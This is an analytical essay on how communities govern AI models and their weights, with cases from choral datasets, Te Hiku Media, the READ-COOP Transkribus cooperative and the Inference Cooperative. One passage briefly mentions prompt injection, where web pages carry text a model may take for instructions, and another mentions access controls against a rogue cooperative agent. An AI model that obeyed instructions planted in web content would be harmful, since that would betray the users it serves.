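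A developer who publishes a model must use the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. Anyone may then copy and adapt the model for non-commercial purposes if they give credit and release their own version on the same terms. These terms follow the majority in the Polis vote fairly closely, but they do less for the singers who wanted their choirs credited. The licence protects credit for whoever the developer names when publishing the model, so the choirs depend on the developer to name them.

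If the choirs came to regret a published model, neither they nor Serpentine could recall it. Serpentine can withdraw its permission to use the recordings, but Creative Commons licences are irrevocable for people who keep to their terms. A developer who would rather not share a model can keep its weights private and let people use it through a website. That probably doesn't count as publishing or distributing the model, so the duty to share would not apply.

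The last row of the table matters most for control of the model. When the licence ends, the licensee must "immediately and irreversibly delete all copies of the Datasets", but no clause requires it to delete models. Permission to train also ends, though a developer may keep any model it trained before then. Serpentine could have required developers to delete models in the same contract, but some might have refused to sign because they could lose a year's work when the licence lapsed.

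For now, the intermediary's best protection is that it has released little. By May 2025 only a compressed 5.81 GB preview was available. Anyone who wanted it had to leave contact details, and commercial users had to negotiate a separate licence. People who sang at the exhibition's closing event were less well placed than the choirs, because Serpentine invited audience members to join a final recording for the dataset after the survey results were out.

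### Consent to training without control of the model

In *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) place the choral project in a wider pattern. They separate three layers at which artists can govern their work: storage (where the files are and who can reach them), circulation (credit, payment and the right to withdraw) and learning (training and the resulting model). They argue that artists' groups have established control over storage and circulation, but that in learning they have secured only consent to training. The choirs agreed to the training, but they do not decide who may adapt the model, on what terms it circulates or what happens to it after the exhibition.

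The dataset licence shows that this is a little too stark, because singers' votes helped to shape its rule governing published models. But Serpentine has the power to enforce or waive that rule, and the rule applies to people who take the dataset under this licence. Whether IRCAM and the artists accepted similar terms for the exhibition's own models depends on their agreements with Serpentine. So Perry and colleagues seem right about who is in charge.

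For comparison, they use the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative despite its name. A gallery that dissolved in 2023 returned its assets to its artists, who now own the cooperative. Each studio keeps its own archive, with linked copies in other studios to guard against loss. Members vote every quarter on who looks after the system, and the cooperative shares out a commission on sales once a year. According to *Teams of Care*, by Harsanyi, Nichole and colleagues, the founding group was made up of five artists, six conservators, two developers and the gallery's founder.

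TRANSFER's members have much more power than the choristers. They own the body that holds the work, and any of them can withdraw work from the archive. Yet Perry and colleagues point out that "no equivalent operation exists for a model trained on it", and the members' ownership of the archive does not extend to the weights. Kelani Nichole, who founded the gallery, co-wrote the paper and may have had reason to present TRANSFER favourably, but the paper states this limit plainly.

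Federated learning is sometimes offered as a technical remedy. The data stays on each person's device, and only updates to the model leave it. Google has long trained its phone keyboard this way. The choirs would have kept their recordings at home while a central server combined the updates into one model. As Perry and colleagues argue, whoever runs that server still ends up with the model, so the singers would have better privacy but no more say over the model.

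Their own proposals are harder to carry out. They want contributors to be able to set terms for a trained model, including withdrawal from it, but they accept that "a model does not forget on request". A collective that could afford it might promise to retrain the model at fixed intervals, say once a year, without the work of members who have left. Perry and colleagues also worry about who does the stewardship, since unpaid work falls to people who can afford to do it.

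### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, took over the third layer as well. It belongs collectively to five Māori iwi, or tribes. It wanted to transcribe decades of its radio recordings in Māori, but no company offered a good enough speech recogniser. In 2018 Te Hiku ran a competition in which people read phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech, as Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022. Te Hiku used this speech to train its own recogniser, which at first was about 86% accurate. By 2024 Nvidia, whose chips and software Te Hiku uses, put the accuracy at 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

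Companies asked Te Hiku for the recordings, and it refused. Any archive, or the choirs' intermediary, could do the same. But Te Hiku also held the weights of a working speech recogniser, so it could refuse without depriving Māori speakers of the technology, whereas with only recordings, each refusal would have delayed it. Te Hiku could also keep the model and offer transcription as a service on its own terms.

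Those terms rest on kaitiakitanga, a Māori principle of guardianship. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the data, not its owner. Its Kaitiakitanga Licence gives access to organisations that agree to respect Māori values, use the data only in ways the speakers consented to, and pass the benefits back to Māori. Te Hiku does not accept that open release is the fair default, because many indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open technology while large companies have plenty. Perry and colleagues make a similar point about open data in general. Serpentine's licence, by contrast, requires published models to be open to all non-commercial users.

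A judge might struggle to decide whether a company had respected Māori values. Te Hiku relies less on judges because it can cut off a client who uses the model through its servers. It would need a judge only if it had let the client take a copy of the weights.

The five powers are distributed differently in the two projects. The choirs could influence the training data mainly by refusing to sing, since the artists wrote the songbook and the dataset marks which takes went into IRCAM's model. Te Hiku decides what to collect and what to train on. If its recogniser mistranscribes speakers from one district, Te Hiku can record more of them and retrain it, whereas a choir that dislikes how a model renders its sound can only complain to the people who hold the weights. Serpentine sets the rules for the choral data after listening to the singers, while Te Hiku sets its own. IRCAM, the artists or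 a later licensee can run a choral model or switch it off. The choirs cannot do either, nor can they take a model away or have it deleted. Te Hiku can do all of this with the copies it holds.

Te Hiku holds these powers as an organisation. A woman who read forty phrases for the competition cannot order it to retrain the model, and her recordings shaped the same weights as everyone else's. If she belongs to one of the five iwi, she can put pressure on the broadcaster through her iwi. This seems acceptable for a recogniser that serves a whole language, but it would be much less acceptable for a model that imitated her.

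In 2019 the New Zealand government granted Te Hiku NZ$13 million over seven years for Papa Reo, a language technology programme that covers more than the recogniser. Few choirs, or groups of people with personal assistants, could raise that much. They could manage with less, because adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper than building speech technology for a language that has little of it, but they would still have to pay engineers every year.

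Te Hiku also cannot stop others from training on Māori speech. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recogniser it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including 1,381 hours in Māori, more than four times what the competition collected. Members of Te Hiku's team objected publicly in early 2023, but anyone could already download Whisper's weights for free. The seven-year grant was due to run out around 2026, so Te Hiku has to find other money for its engineers and machines while competing with free models.

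## Transkribus: a cooperative that hosts the models its users train

Transkribus is a web service for reading old documents. Its users train their own models, often for a single person's handwriting, whereas Te Hiku built one recogniser for a whole language. A historian might make a model that reads one seventeenth-century merchant's handwriting well and everybody else's badly. The service is owned by READ-COOP, a cooperative in which any user can buy a share and a vote. This arrangement comes closer to personal models under collective ownership than the choirs or Te Hiku do. But the person whose handwriting a model has learned is usually long dead, so the relevant question is how much control the historian has over the model she made.

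### Training a model on one person's handwriting

The historian uploads photographs of the merchant's letters. The software finds the lines of text on each page, and one of the platform's public models (there were 230 in October 2024) produces a draft transcript, which she corrects line by line. The corrected pages are her "ground truth", pairs of an image and a transcript that she vouches for. She uses them to train her own model on READ-COOP's machines, then runs it on letters she has not transcribed and corrects its mistakes. If it still makes too many, she trains it again with the newly corrected pages added.

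In *The artificial intelligence cooperative*, Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025) report an average of one wrong character in twenty (5%) for handwriting. That average comes from validation pages, which developers also use to steer training, so errors may be more common on new documents. The paper is the main account of READ-COOP, and seven of its nine authors declare that they are board members and individual members of the cooperative.

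### Why the founders chose a cooperative

Two European Commission grants, worth €10.6 million together, paid for the research behind Transkribus. The second grant ended on 30 June 2019, when the service had about 26,000 registered users and needed an income of its own. READ-COOP's founders set up the cooperative the next day as a European Cooperative Society, an EU legal form for cooperatives that have members in more than one country and at least €30,000 in capital. READ-COOP has to make a profit, but it spends the profit on the platform and pays none to its members.

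Günter Mühlberger, who led the second project at the University of Innsbruck, gave his reasons for choosing a cooperative in the 2015 grant proposal. A cooperative exists to serve its members, who are also its customers. In Austria, a member owes at most twice what she paid for her share if the cooperative goes bankrupt. She can sell the share only at face value, which rules out speculation. This rule matters most for control, because an investor has little to gain from buying up a company whose shares can't rise in price.

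Terras gave Park (2025) a further reason in *Melissa Terras on why cooperatives are the future of AI*, an interview on the Transkribus blog. Many libraries and archives lacked the skills to run open-source tools on their own servers, and the large technology companies had not trained their products well enough on historical text. Advisers to university spin-outs were less enthusiastic, since they were used to limited companies in which the university takes a stake, and READ-COOP was the first Austrian spin-out to become a cooperative.

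According to Terras and colleagues, every co-owner would have to agree before anyone could sell READ-COOP or turn it into a conventional company. If the statutes do require this, its members are far better protected than those of Mountain Equipment Co-op, whose board sold the business without asking them. The drawback is that READ-COOP cannot bring in an investor when money runs short and can only ask members to buy more shares.

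### Shares, votes and the people without either

An individual joins by buying one share for €250 and has one vote, however many more shares she buys. An institution has to buy at least four shares, for €1,000, which give it one vote. It can reach the maximum of five votes by buying twenty shares for €5,000. Members also pay an annual fee, which Transkribus sets at 25% of the purchase price, so an individual with one share pays €62.50 a year and an institution with four pays €250. This departs from the usual cooperative rule of one vote per member, but it limits how many votes an institution can buy.

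The table gives the position in October 2024.

| Type of member | Percentage of members | Percentage of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Private individuals | 45% | 10% |
| Universities | 17% | 19% |
| Libraries | 10% | 21% |
| Archives | 10% | 16% |
| Companies | 6% | 10% |
| Others, such as museums and academies | 12% | 24% |

Terras and colleagues describe individuals' share of the vote as low, but it is probably well above 10%. If each individual holds a single share, the institutions together own nine times as many shares but need four for each vote. They therefore have at most nine votes for every four held by individuals, which gives individuals about 30% of the total or more.

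The larger imbalance is between members and non-members. In October 2024 READ-COOP had 227 members, and Transkribus had 235,000 user accounts, about a thousand for each member. Membership reached 237 that December, according to the poster *READ-COOP and Transkribus*, and 255 by the 2025 general meeting. It seems to have grown little since, as *A cooperative to unlock our written past*, READ-COOP's page for prospective members, listed "250+" in mid-2026. User accounts were growing by about 7,000 a month in mid-2024. At that pace there would be more than 400,000 by the end of 2026, or about 1,600 for each member.

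These ratios exaggerate the gap somewhat. Opening an account is free, and many people presumably try the service only once. A national archive also counts as one member, although it can share its access with up to 15 people, according to Transkribus' *READ-COOP Membership*. Their seats carry no vote, however, and even if every institution had filled all 15 seats in October 2024, members and seat-holders together would have numbered fewer than 2,000 people, under 1% of accounts.

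Membership fees cover only a small part of the platform's costs. At the minimum rates, 227 members would have contributed roughly €38,000 a year to an organisation with 36 staff. The rest has to come from page credits, subscriptions and large transcription contracts. Members buy these too, at a discount, but READ-COOP also depends on many customers who have no say in how it is run, and it has a strong interest in keeping them.

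### Attendance at the general meetings

Members vote on changes to the statutes and policies and oversee the finances. A board of two to five directors, at least two of them employees, manages the business between meetings. Terras and colleagues took the following figures from the annual general meeting records, counting members who sent a proxy as present.

| Year | Members present | Percentage of members | Percentage of votes |
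|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 of 55 | 62% | 82% |
| 2021 | 49 of 87 | 56% | 69% |
| 2022 | 41 of 113 | 36% | 54% |
| 2023 | 58 of 147 | 39% | 51% |
| 2024 | 61 of 209 | 29% | 36% |
| 2025 | 75 of 255 | 29% | 41% |

They report an average attendance of 42% and call this exceptional, citing earlier research in which at least 95% of cooperative members took no part in governance. That average counts each meeting equally, although the cooperative had 55 members in 2020 and 255 in 2025. Pooling all six meetings gives 37%, and attendance in the last two years was 29%, which is still high for a cooperative. The number of people taking part has more than doubled, but membership has grown faster. Every year, the percentage of votes present was higher than the percentage of members present, so institutions with several votes must have been more likely to take part than members with one.

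We can't tell from good attendance how much the members decided. The examples of members' influence that Terras and colleagues give are mostly consultations, about a new pricing system, the move from a desktop program to a website, and a new logo. Members can also ask the staff questions in a private chat channel and at monthly meetings, which drew 50 to 75 members during 2024.

A survey of members in autumn 2023 received 34 replies, more than half from people who had joined in the first eighteen months. Almost all respondents (94%) said membership made them feel "engaged". When asked about the drawbacks, one said that Transkribus was expensive and "you don't own the model data".

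### Who owns a trained model, and who can have the file

The contract determines whether that member was right. READ-COOP's *General Terms and Conditions* (2024), last updated in May 2025, apply to both members and other users. Under clause 6.2.1, the historian keeps ownership of the images she uploads, the results of processing them, and her training data, but the clause does not mention trained models.

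According to *Transkribus*, an online guide for communities working on their own languages, the clause also covers models. Some of READ-COOP's terms support this reading. They define user content as everything users provide, upload or "generate" through its services, and elsewhere they refer to "your custom-trained models". If the historian shares her model, READ-COOP passes on the right to use it to other users under the licence she has granted, which makes sense only if the right was hers to grant. However, READ-COOP reserves every right it has not explicitly granted. Austrian law governs the contract, and courts applying it interpret unclear wording against whoever drafted it, so a court might well decide that the model belongs to her.

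The user would then own the model but be unable to get a copy of it. Terras and colleagues confirm that models cannot leave READ-COOP's infrastructure, and the terms don't oblige READ-COOP to hand one over. Any right to demand a copy would have to come from data portability legislation.

Under the version of READ-COOP's *General Terms and Conditions* (2024) valid from 10 January 2024, users were "free to export the model files" of models they had trained. READ-COOP removed that sentence in November. Transkribus' *Upcoming Changes to Our Terms and Conditions* (2024), which announced the new terms, told users that READ-COOP had added detail about sharing models publicly and that its practices would stay the same. The announcement did not mention exporting.

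READ-COOP may have been right about its practices, because it seems never to have built the export function. But the historian lost the right to insist on her file. Before November 2024, she could have pointed to the sentence, and READ-COOP would have had to supply the file or break its contract.

She gives READ-COOP a free, worldwide licence to use her content for "providing and improving" its products for as long as her intellectual property rights last. This lets READ-COOP use her corrected transcripts to train general models such as Text Titan, which subscribers pay to use. The January terms had already allowed this. Under the standard terms, she cannot refuse this and keep her account. She may delete her content at any time, but READ-COOP may keep copies of anything that is not personal data and continue using them for the same purposes. Guaranteed deletion is a separate service, for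 which READ-COOP may charge.

These terms are easier to accept for a dead merchant's letters than for a living person's. READ-COOP forbids users to upload personal data without a further agreement, and its standard terms exclude especially sensitive data, such as health records, altogether. The woman with the faulty assistant could not have trained a model on her ten years of messages under the standard contract.

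### The dispute with Clérice

*Open Research Europe*, which published the paper, also publishes its reviews and the reviewers' names. Thibault Clérice, a researcher at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, refused in February 2025 to approve the first version. He declared that he had helped develop eScriptorium, an open-source rival to Transkribus, and that some might see this as a competing interest, though not a financial one. He thought its effect was limited because the paper was about READ-COOP as a company, not Transkribus as a tool. That understates the effect a little, since several of his objections concern the openness of the models, where the two tools differ most. But readers can check his most damaging objections without relying on him. The export sentence is in the January terms but missing from the current ones, and Terras and colleagues agree that users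 cannot take models out of Transkribus.

Clérice also doubted that the cooperative form explained the platform's success. Transkribus was the first service to let people transcribe old handwriting automatically without setting up machine learning themselves. Historians and archives often work together on grants, so when one partner uses Transkribus, the others have a reason to follow, especially because its models work nowhere else. Free credits also draw in newcomers, and an ordinary company could have grown in the same way.

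The dates give him some support, since the service already had nearly 26,000 users before READ-COOP existed. It has also grown ninefold under the cooperative. Neither fact settles the matter without a comparable service under ordinary ownership. The cooperative form more plausibly explains why no larger company has bought Transkribus.

Terras and colleagues accepted much of this in their revision. They added a discussion of the advantage of arriving first, and they now acknowledge that free credits, combined with closed models, work as "an effective user retention mechanism". The other reviewer, Trebor Scholz, who studies platform cooperatives at The New School, had doubted that 84% of members attended monthly meetings. That figure covered only people who answered the survey. The revision adds attendance records, which show that about a quarter of all members usually came.

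Scholz had also objected that READ-COOP, with its €10.6 million in grants, was too unusual for other cooperatives to copy. The revised paper calls READ-COOP an outlier but still offers it as "a blueprint" for others. Scholz approved this version in October 2025. Clérice's refusal to approve the paper still stands, but it applies to the first version.

They disagreed most sharply over a comparison with OpenAI. Clérice argued that READ-COOP does much the same thing, because it improves its models with users' data, sells the result and does not release the weights. Terras and colleagues called the comparison "rather misleading", replying that READ-COOP sells the use of its models and not the models themselves, that no shareholder profits from it, and that anyone can join and vote. They are more convincing on money and membership, but Clérice is right about the weights, since buying a vote does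 not give a user the weights of the model she trained.

In their reply, Terras and colleagues did not address the missing sentence about export. They defend closed models in general by arguing that READ-COOP depends on the income from them and that large AI companies would copy anything it published. This is a good reason not to publish Text Titan, but a weaker reason to withhold a model from the historian who trained it.

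There may be a technical problem with giving her the model if she trained it on top of one of READ-COOP's. The finished file would contain most of READ-COOP's weights with her changes mixed in, so giving it to her would also give away READ-COOP's weights. An adapter would keep her changes separate, but she would still need READ-COOP's model to run it. A model trained from scratch on only her own pages would not have this problem.

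### The five powers, with and without a share

The historian has more control over the training data than over anything else, but owning a share in the cooperative adds little to that control. Any user decides which pages go into her own model. READ-COOP's directors told Park (2026), for *Bringing AI back to the community*, that in early 2026 they were also planning a way to keep dated versions of a training set, so that a colleague could see exactly what a model was trained on. Under the standard terms, no user, member or not, can keep her pages out of READ-COOP's general models.

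She can change the weights only by training again, using the methods the platform offers. If the model keeps misreading the merchant's abbreviations, she can transcribe more of them and retrain. If the problem is in the software, any user can write to the help desk. A member can also raise it with the engineers in the members' channel and press for a fix at the next monthly meeting.

A user who trains a model sets some of the rules for its use. Nobody else can use it unless she shares it, she can share it with or without the training pages, and she can withdraw it later by writing to READ-COOP. READ-COOP sets all the other rules, including prices and the free allowance, which fell from 100 credits a month in the January 2024 terms to 50 in the current ones. A user who dislikes such a change can accept it or close her account, whereas a member of the cooperative can argue about it beforehand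 and vote on policies at the general meeting.

READ-COOP alone decides whether the model runs. The terms in force in January 2024 required it to give two months' notice before shutting Transkribus down. The current terms include no notice period and allow it to delete everything users have uploaded or created. An institution can pay to have READ-COOP's staff install a version on the institution's own servers, which makes a sudden loss less likely, but READ-COOP also writes the licence for that version. Members' main protection is that they would have to be persuaded that closing was necessary.

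Neither kind of user can take the model away, but both can take nearly everything that went into it. Transkribus exports images, transcripts and page layouts in open formats, although someone who has cancelled a subscription may first have to cut her files down to the free storage limit. Many users already take their data elsewhere. In October 2024, 22 of the 102 datasets listed on HTR-United, a public catalogue of training data for such models, came from Transkribus. A user who leaves could train a replacement in eScriptorium, if she or a colleague can run it, but she would lose the benefit of READ-COOP's own models and have to pay for the training again. Apple's developers were in the opposite position, since they kept their adapter files but lost the system that ran them.

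The directors told Park that knowledge created on the platform should remain "under the control of those who produce it". This is largely true of transcripts, but making it true of models would require a change in the terms, which a member can ask for. *The cooperative governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Mannan, Pek and Papadimitropoulos, 2025) analyses the platform's models as a commons, using principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom drew from communities that manage shared resources well. One principle is that most people affected by the rules should be able to take part in changing them. Few Transkribus users can, but a vote costs an individual only €312.50 in the first year.

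Suppose the historian joined and proposed restoring the export sentence. Only two-fifths of all votes were present at the 2025 meeting, so if a simple majority were enough, about a fifth of all votes would have carried the motion there. She would have to persuade the institutions, which hold most of the votes. Some have trained models and might want the files. But the institutions also rely on READ-COOP to keep Transkribus running, and might hesitate to make it easier for paying customers to leave.

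## The Inference Cooperative: members who choose models they did not train

Nathan Schneider, who teaches at a university in Colorado and has advised many cooperative start-ups, started the Inference Cooperative in late September 2026 by registering a web address and connecting existing open-source programs. In *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* (2026), Schneider writes that a basic chatbot was working within a day or two. READ-COOP, by contrast, began with €10.6 million of publicly funded research behind it. The Inference Cooperative buys inference from companies that run open-weight models, none of which it trained. Members use the models through a chat page or connect their own software to the service.

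Members of the Inference Cooperative choose how much to pay in dues, starting at $5 a month. The cooperative says every member gets a vote and $15 of monthly credit, whatever they pay, and that many pay $15. A member who pays $5 and uses all her credit probably costs the others money, unless the cooperative prices credit well above what its suppliers charge. The cooperative expects to have to change the dues scale as usage grows, and says members will decide how.

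A member can pick the model and supplier for each conversation. If she cares most about privacy, she can choose models that run in encrypted enclaves, where the cooperative says even its own staff cannot read her messages. She can also choose suppliers that use only renewable energy, or models developed as public goods. Schneider had spent the summer trying suppliers from a small computer at home, and found none that offered everything he wanted.

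Schneider started with inference because a small group can afford it. Training a large model takes a great deal of money upfront, but the cost of inference rises with use. Fifty people can start by paying only for what they use and hope for better prices as more join. Schneider had already proposed a much bigger cooperative, owned by American universities, in *An inference cooperative for academic AI*. It would have rented servers at first and perhaps owned data centres later. He grew impatient while talks about it continued, and started the smaller one.

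### A founder's charter and a members' charter

The cooperative's first charter gave Schneider all the power but required that to change once there were 50 members. It reached 50 in about a month, and members then agreed to a new charter. Schneider writes that it lets them adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager, though they had not dismissed him as of November.

It was sensible to fix the number in advance, since a founder who holds all the power can usually find a reason to keep it longer. The legal force of the members' vote is less clear, because the cooperative is not a legal entity of its own. Its fiscal sponsor is Metagov, a nonprofit research network on online governance. A fiscal sponsor generally receives a project's money and takes legal responsibility for the project. If the board ignored them, members would have to rely on the charter and on whatever Metagov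 has agreed to, whereas READ-COOP's members can rely on European cooperative law. Schneider also co-leads Metagov, so if members dismissed him against his will, he would still help to run the organisation that sponsors their cooperative. In return, members get what he describes as the "locks on capital and mission" of US nonprofit law, which make it hard for anyone to sell the cooperative for private gain.

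After a dismissal, members would also need the passwords. Inference Cooperative's *Agentic systems* sets out who can do what on the cooperative's machines. An AI agent, Inferencebot, runs the service day to day and holds the master credentials for the gateway, the software that passes requests to the models. It takes instructions only from the general manager and one other named account. A human operator has full control of the machine that the agents run on. These are good precautions against a rogue agent or an intruder, but members would depend on someone to hand over the accounts.

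### What members can decide about a model's behaviour

Members of the Inference Cooperative decide where its models run. On 25 November 2026 they approved a scope for the *Compute Working Group* under which any change to the computing infrastructure needs their approval and the group carries out a proposal only if there is consensus. The cooperative also decides which models to offer, so members can drop a model whose behaviour they dislike.

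Members can also change what a model does in the chat without changing its weights. In *Decide whether web search should be on by default*, jbwexler (2026) put one such choice to them. New users probably expect the chat to search the web, but a web page can contain text that a model mistakes for instructions, and one member wanted each user to accept that risk knowingly. Another member, Ed Summers, then checked the configuration files. Search appeared to be on in one version and off in the other, and he could not tell which one the server was using. Even if members had already voted, someone would still have had to find out which file to edit.

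A more serious choice is whether to let models run code. The cooperative's own agent put this to members as an open question in *Code execution in the chat* (inference-bot, 2026). The chat cannot run code now, and adding the feature would mean operating a separate, sealed-off service for unchecked programs written by a model.

A cooperative can also write the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. In his proposal for universities, Schneider wanted each campus to write its own, for example to make a model explain steps instead of just giving the answer. He also conceded that "there is no way to guarantee guardrails", and a cooperative's instructions are no more certain to work than a university's.

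Everything else about the models' behaviour comes from the laboratories that made them. The cooperative relies largely on Chinese open-weight models, including versions of GLM and DeepSeek. Their makers chose the training data, and training determined what the models know, what they refuse and how readily they agree with a user. If a DeepSeek model flatters people, members can tell it not to or replace it. They could in principle retrain it, since they can get the weights, but they would need somewhere to run the altered copy because the suppliers' ordinary service runs the same model for everyone.

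### Public models and borrowed Macs

Schneider also advised the founders of the Public AI Inference Utility, which he describes as a consumer cooperative providing Switzerland's "sovereign" models. Swiss universities trained these models, so the most expensive work was finished before the Utility offered them. Civic Tech Field Guide's *a laboratory for digital governance* lists the Utility among Metagov's projects, so it is closely related to the Inference Cooperative.

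Organisations that support Public AI supply its inference, according to the project's *Become an Inference Partner*. This removes a large bill, but a partner that pays for the machines can stop paying, and users have less influence over a donor than over a company that wants their money. A public institution may be more willing than a distant commercial laboratory to listen when users complain about a model's training data, though neither cooperative's users can order a change to the base model.

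A third project, co/core, avoids data centres. It was founded by Graze, a company that works on user-controlled social media feeds. Graze points to 12 June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. There was no clean way to block only foreign nationals, so the models became unavailable to everyone. Such an order could not so easily stop an open-weight model running on thousands of private computers.

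Members of co/core lend one another spare time on their own computers, which for now have to be Macs. Belshaw explains in *An AI (compute) cooperative* that an open standard covers how one machine requests inference from another and how the network keeps a signed public record of what happened. If the woman with the faulty assistant ran her personal model this way, she would expose her adapter, and her friend's confidences, to a stranger unless the software could keep the Mac's owner out. If the stranger copied the model, the signed record might show only that he had run it.

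Field Station, a small group in the north-east of England, planned to test co/core but switched to SwarmLLM, which splits one model among the computers in a room and gives bigger slices to the more capable machines. Belshaw and Watson (2026) explain in *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised* that they wanted something a group could try together in an hour, while co/core is a network for exchanging work over time. They still thought co/core's kind of exchange was worth testing, so their decision provides little evidence of whether co/core works.

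Bell raises a more damaging doubt in *The logical destination of LLMs*, which is that networks like this will end up serving a few technology enthusiasts because the economics do not work for anyone else. Bell may be right about price, but people who fear another order like the one in June may be willing to pay more or wait longer for an answer.

### The buyers' club objection

Critics could fairly compare a cooperative with no base model of its own to a buyers' club, which chooses between brands and negotiates the price but has no part in making the product. The Inference Cooperative's members do not choose the training data or change the weights. They set some of the rules of use and can stop offering a model, though the supplier will go on running it for other customers. Being able to take the model with them adds little, because anybody may download the open weights and the model contains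 nothing of the member's own.

A rough cost estimate helps show how far such a group could go beyond buying. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model processes. This estimate assumes that a rented data-centre chip costs $3 an hour and does 400 trillion useful calculations a second. Those are round, illustrative numbers, and actual prices depend on the chip, the supplier and the month. The estimate also assumes that a member's ten years of messages come to 5 million tokens and that training goes through them three times.

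| Job | Chips needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train a base model of 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 million chip-hours | $13 million |
| Train one member's adapter for that model | 4.4 chip-hours | $13 |
| Run that model day and night | Four | $8,600 a month |
| Run a model of 7 billion weights day and night | One | $2,200 a month |

The $13 million covers one successful training run and excludes salaries, data and failed attempts. Grants of nearly that size funded Transkribus, but its models remain useful because seventeenth-century handwriting does not change. A general model falls behind within months, so the cooperative would soon need another $13 million, while fifty members paying $15 a month bring in $9,000 a year.

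Running a model is also harder for a small group than Schneider's account of inference suggests. The cost rises with use only if the cooperative buys from a supplier that spreads its machines over many customers. If it rents the machines itself, it pays for them even when no one is using them. At $15 each, it would take about 575 members to keep the larger model running and about 145 for the smaller one, with nothing left over for the staff the cooperative would also need. Upbound, a software company, tried running its own models twice, and Sumbry (2026) reports in *Drinking Our Own Champagne, Part 2* that the most expensive problems produced no error message. A volunteer might not notice such a problem for weeks.

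Investors are unlikely to pay for any of this, for the same reasons that keep them out of READ-COOP. In *The Other AI*, Andi (2026) reports that a READ-COOP member knew of no other cooperatively governed AI project and thought start-up funding was a major reason. Andi, who belongs to the technology cooperative Hypha, points to rural electrification in the United States as a precedent. Private companies saw little profit in wiring the countryside, so from 1936 the federal government helped communities build their own grids. In 2023, 831 electricity distribution cooperatives served 42 million people. Public money could do the same for computing, although an AI chip has to earn back its cost in a few years rather than the decades a power line has.

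The best reply to the objection is that a buyers' club has power if it can leave its supplier. Together AI's *The Open Source AI Stack* says that a customer who keeps each layer of software separate can swap in a new open model "in minutes". Together AI sells inference on open models, so it has a reason to make switching sound easy, but the claim is believable for a chatbot. Several suppliers can run the same weights, and the Inference Cooperative has already replaced its chat program once and added suppliers. A company that raised its prices or read members' messages could lose the whole group in an afternoon. A closed model is available only from its owner and the companies it licenses, so leaving a supplier may mean giving up the model too.

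A cooperative that leaves one supplier still depends on another. In a notice for a talk on community-owned AI, the Platform Cooperativism Consortium (2026) recommends work on how people can remain dependent on others' computing after a model is opened. The cooperative also depends on laboratories to keep publishing models. If the Chinese laboratories stopped, members could keep using the last models released, but those would fall steadily behind newer ones.

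"Buyers' club" fairly describes the cooperative's power over a model, but it leaves out members' control over the service. Like ordinary customers, members can change supplier, but they can also inspect the configuration files, repair the program, vote on the default settings and dismiss the manager.

### What it would take to host members' adapters

Members now get chat, a connection for other software and a vote. If the cooperative also held an adapter for each member, it would come much closer to offering a collectively owned personal model. The adapters would be the cheap part, since training fifty at $13 each would cost $650. Storage would be trivial, given the earlier figures for LoRA adapters, and one running copy of a base model can serve everybody because the software applies each member's correction only to her own requests.

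The cooperative would first need a supplier willing to load its adapters, or a machine of its own. About 150 members could afford to rent a chip and run a base model with 7 billion weights if somebody operated it unpaid. The compute group's tasks already include maintaining computers that the cooperative owns and operates, so members have at least approved that goal.

Switching would then become harder, because an adapter works with only one base model. A member who had trained hers on a GLM model would lose it if the others voted to move to DeepSeek. The remedy is to keep her training examples as well as her adapter, and train a new adapter each time the base model changes. The computing would cost another $13. Most of the work would be checking fifty new assistants, since each might have a fault that the old one lacked, and only the member could say whether hers still sounded like her.

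Storing the training examples would make the cooperative responsible for ten years of somebody's messages, which is a greater responsibility than passing on requests. The cooperative would need to reconsider how it divides passwords, because whoever controls the server could copy both the messages and the adapters. Members might prefer to keep the messages at home and upload them only for training.

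The charter would also have to let each member keep control of her own adapter, however the others voted. The majority could still retire a base model that had become too expensive to run, provided it gave her enough notice to take her adapter and a copy of the base elsewhere.

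## Models governed by token holders: Holly+, Vana and Sentient

In July 2021 the composer Holly Herndon gave other people votes over Holly+, a model of her voice. Holly+ imitates one living singer, whereas members of the Inference Cooperative vote on general models that contain nothing of theirs. Herndon made Holly+ with Never Before Heard Sounds, a music-software studio. Anyone could upload a recording to a website and get back the same tune in Herndon's voice a few minutes later.

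### Who could vote on Herndon's voice

Herndon planned to issue a token called VOICE to friends, relatives, supporters and artists who contributed to the project, according to Vice's *Holly Herndon Deepfaked Herself Into a ‘Digital Twin’ That Sings Any Song*. She ruled out a public sale because she wanted voters to "understand who I am and what I represent". This made it harder for an outsider to buy control of the DAO, but it also meant that Herndon chose the voters. Hundreds of people eventually had a vote, according to Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Digital Identities*. About two years after the launch, in New Suns' *A Q&A with Holly Herndon*, she said she had never met many of them. She also kept a veto over uses of her voice, though she thought she might never use it.

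Token holders voted on which works made with the model should count as official. The DAO turned each approved work into an NFT, a unique blockchain record that people can buy and sell, and auctioned it. According to the Holly+ auction page, half the profits would go to the artist who made the work, 40% to the DAO's treasury and 10% to Herndon for the use of her likeness. A 10% royalty on any resale would be divided in the same proportions. Vice described the 40% as going to the DAO's members, but Herndon's partner, Mat Dryhurst, said in *Holly Herndon on vocal deep fakes and launching her digital twin Holly+* (Yalcinkaya, 2021) that members would vote on how to spend it on the voice. Their tokens therefore gave them no obvious income.

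### Approval without a power to forbid

At the launch, Vice reported that nobody could use a Holly+ song commercially without permission. The rule soon became looser, or perhaps had never been that strict. In August 2021 Dryhurst told Yalcinkaya that people could use the voice for whatever they liked. A listener who heard Holly+ "saying something strange" could check whether the DAO had approved it. Artists were also free to release their submissions on albums or streaming services, according to the auction page. An artist whose song the DAO rejected could still publish it, but without the auction or the official mark.

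Herndon accepted this. By releasing the model, she said in Zora Zine's *Holly Herndon for One for All* (2021), "I have zero control over the context." Certification suits a musician whose audience cares which songs are authentic. It would do little for the woman with the faulty assistant, because her sister would have read the sharp letter before anyone checked whether it was official.

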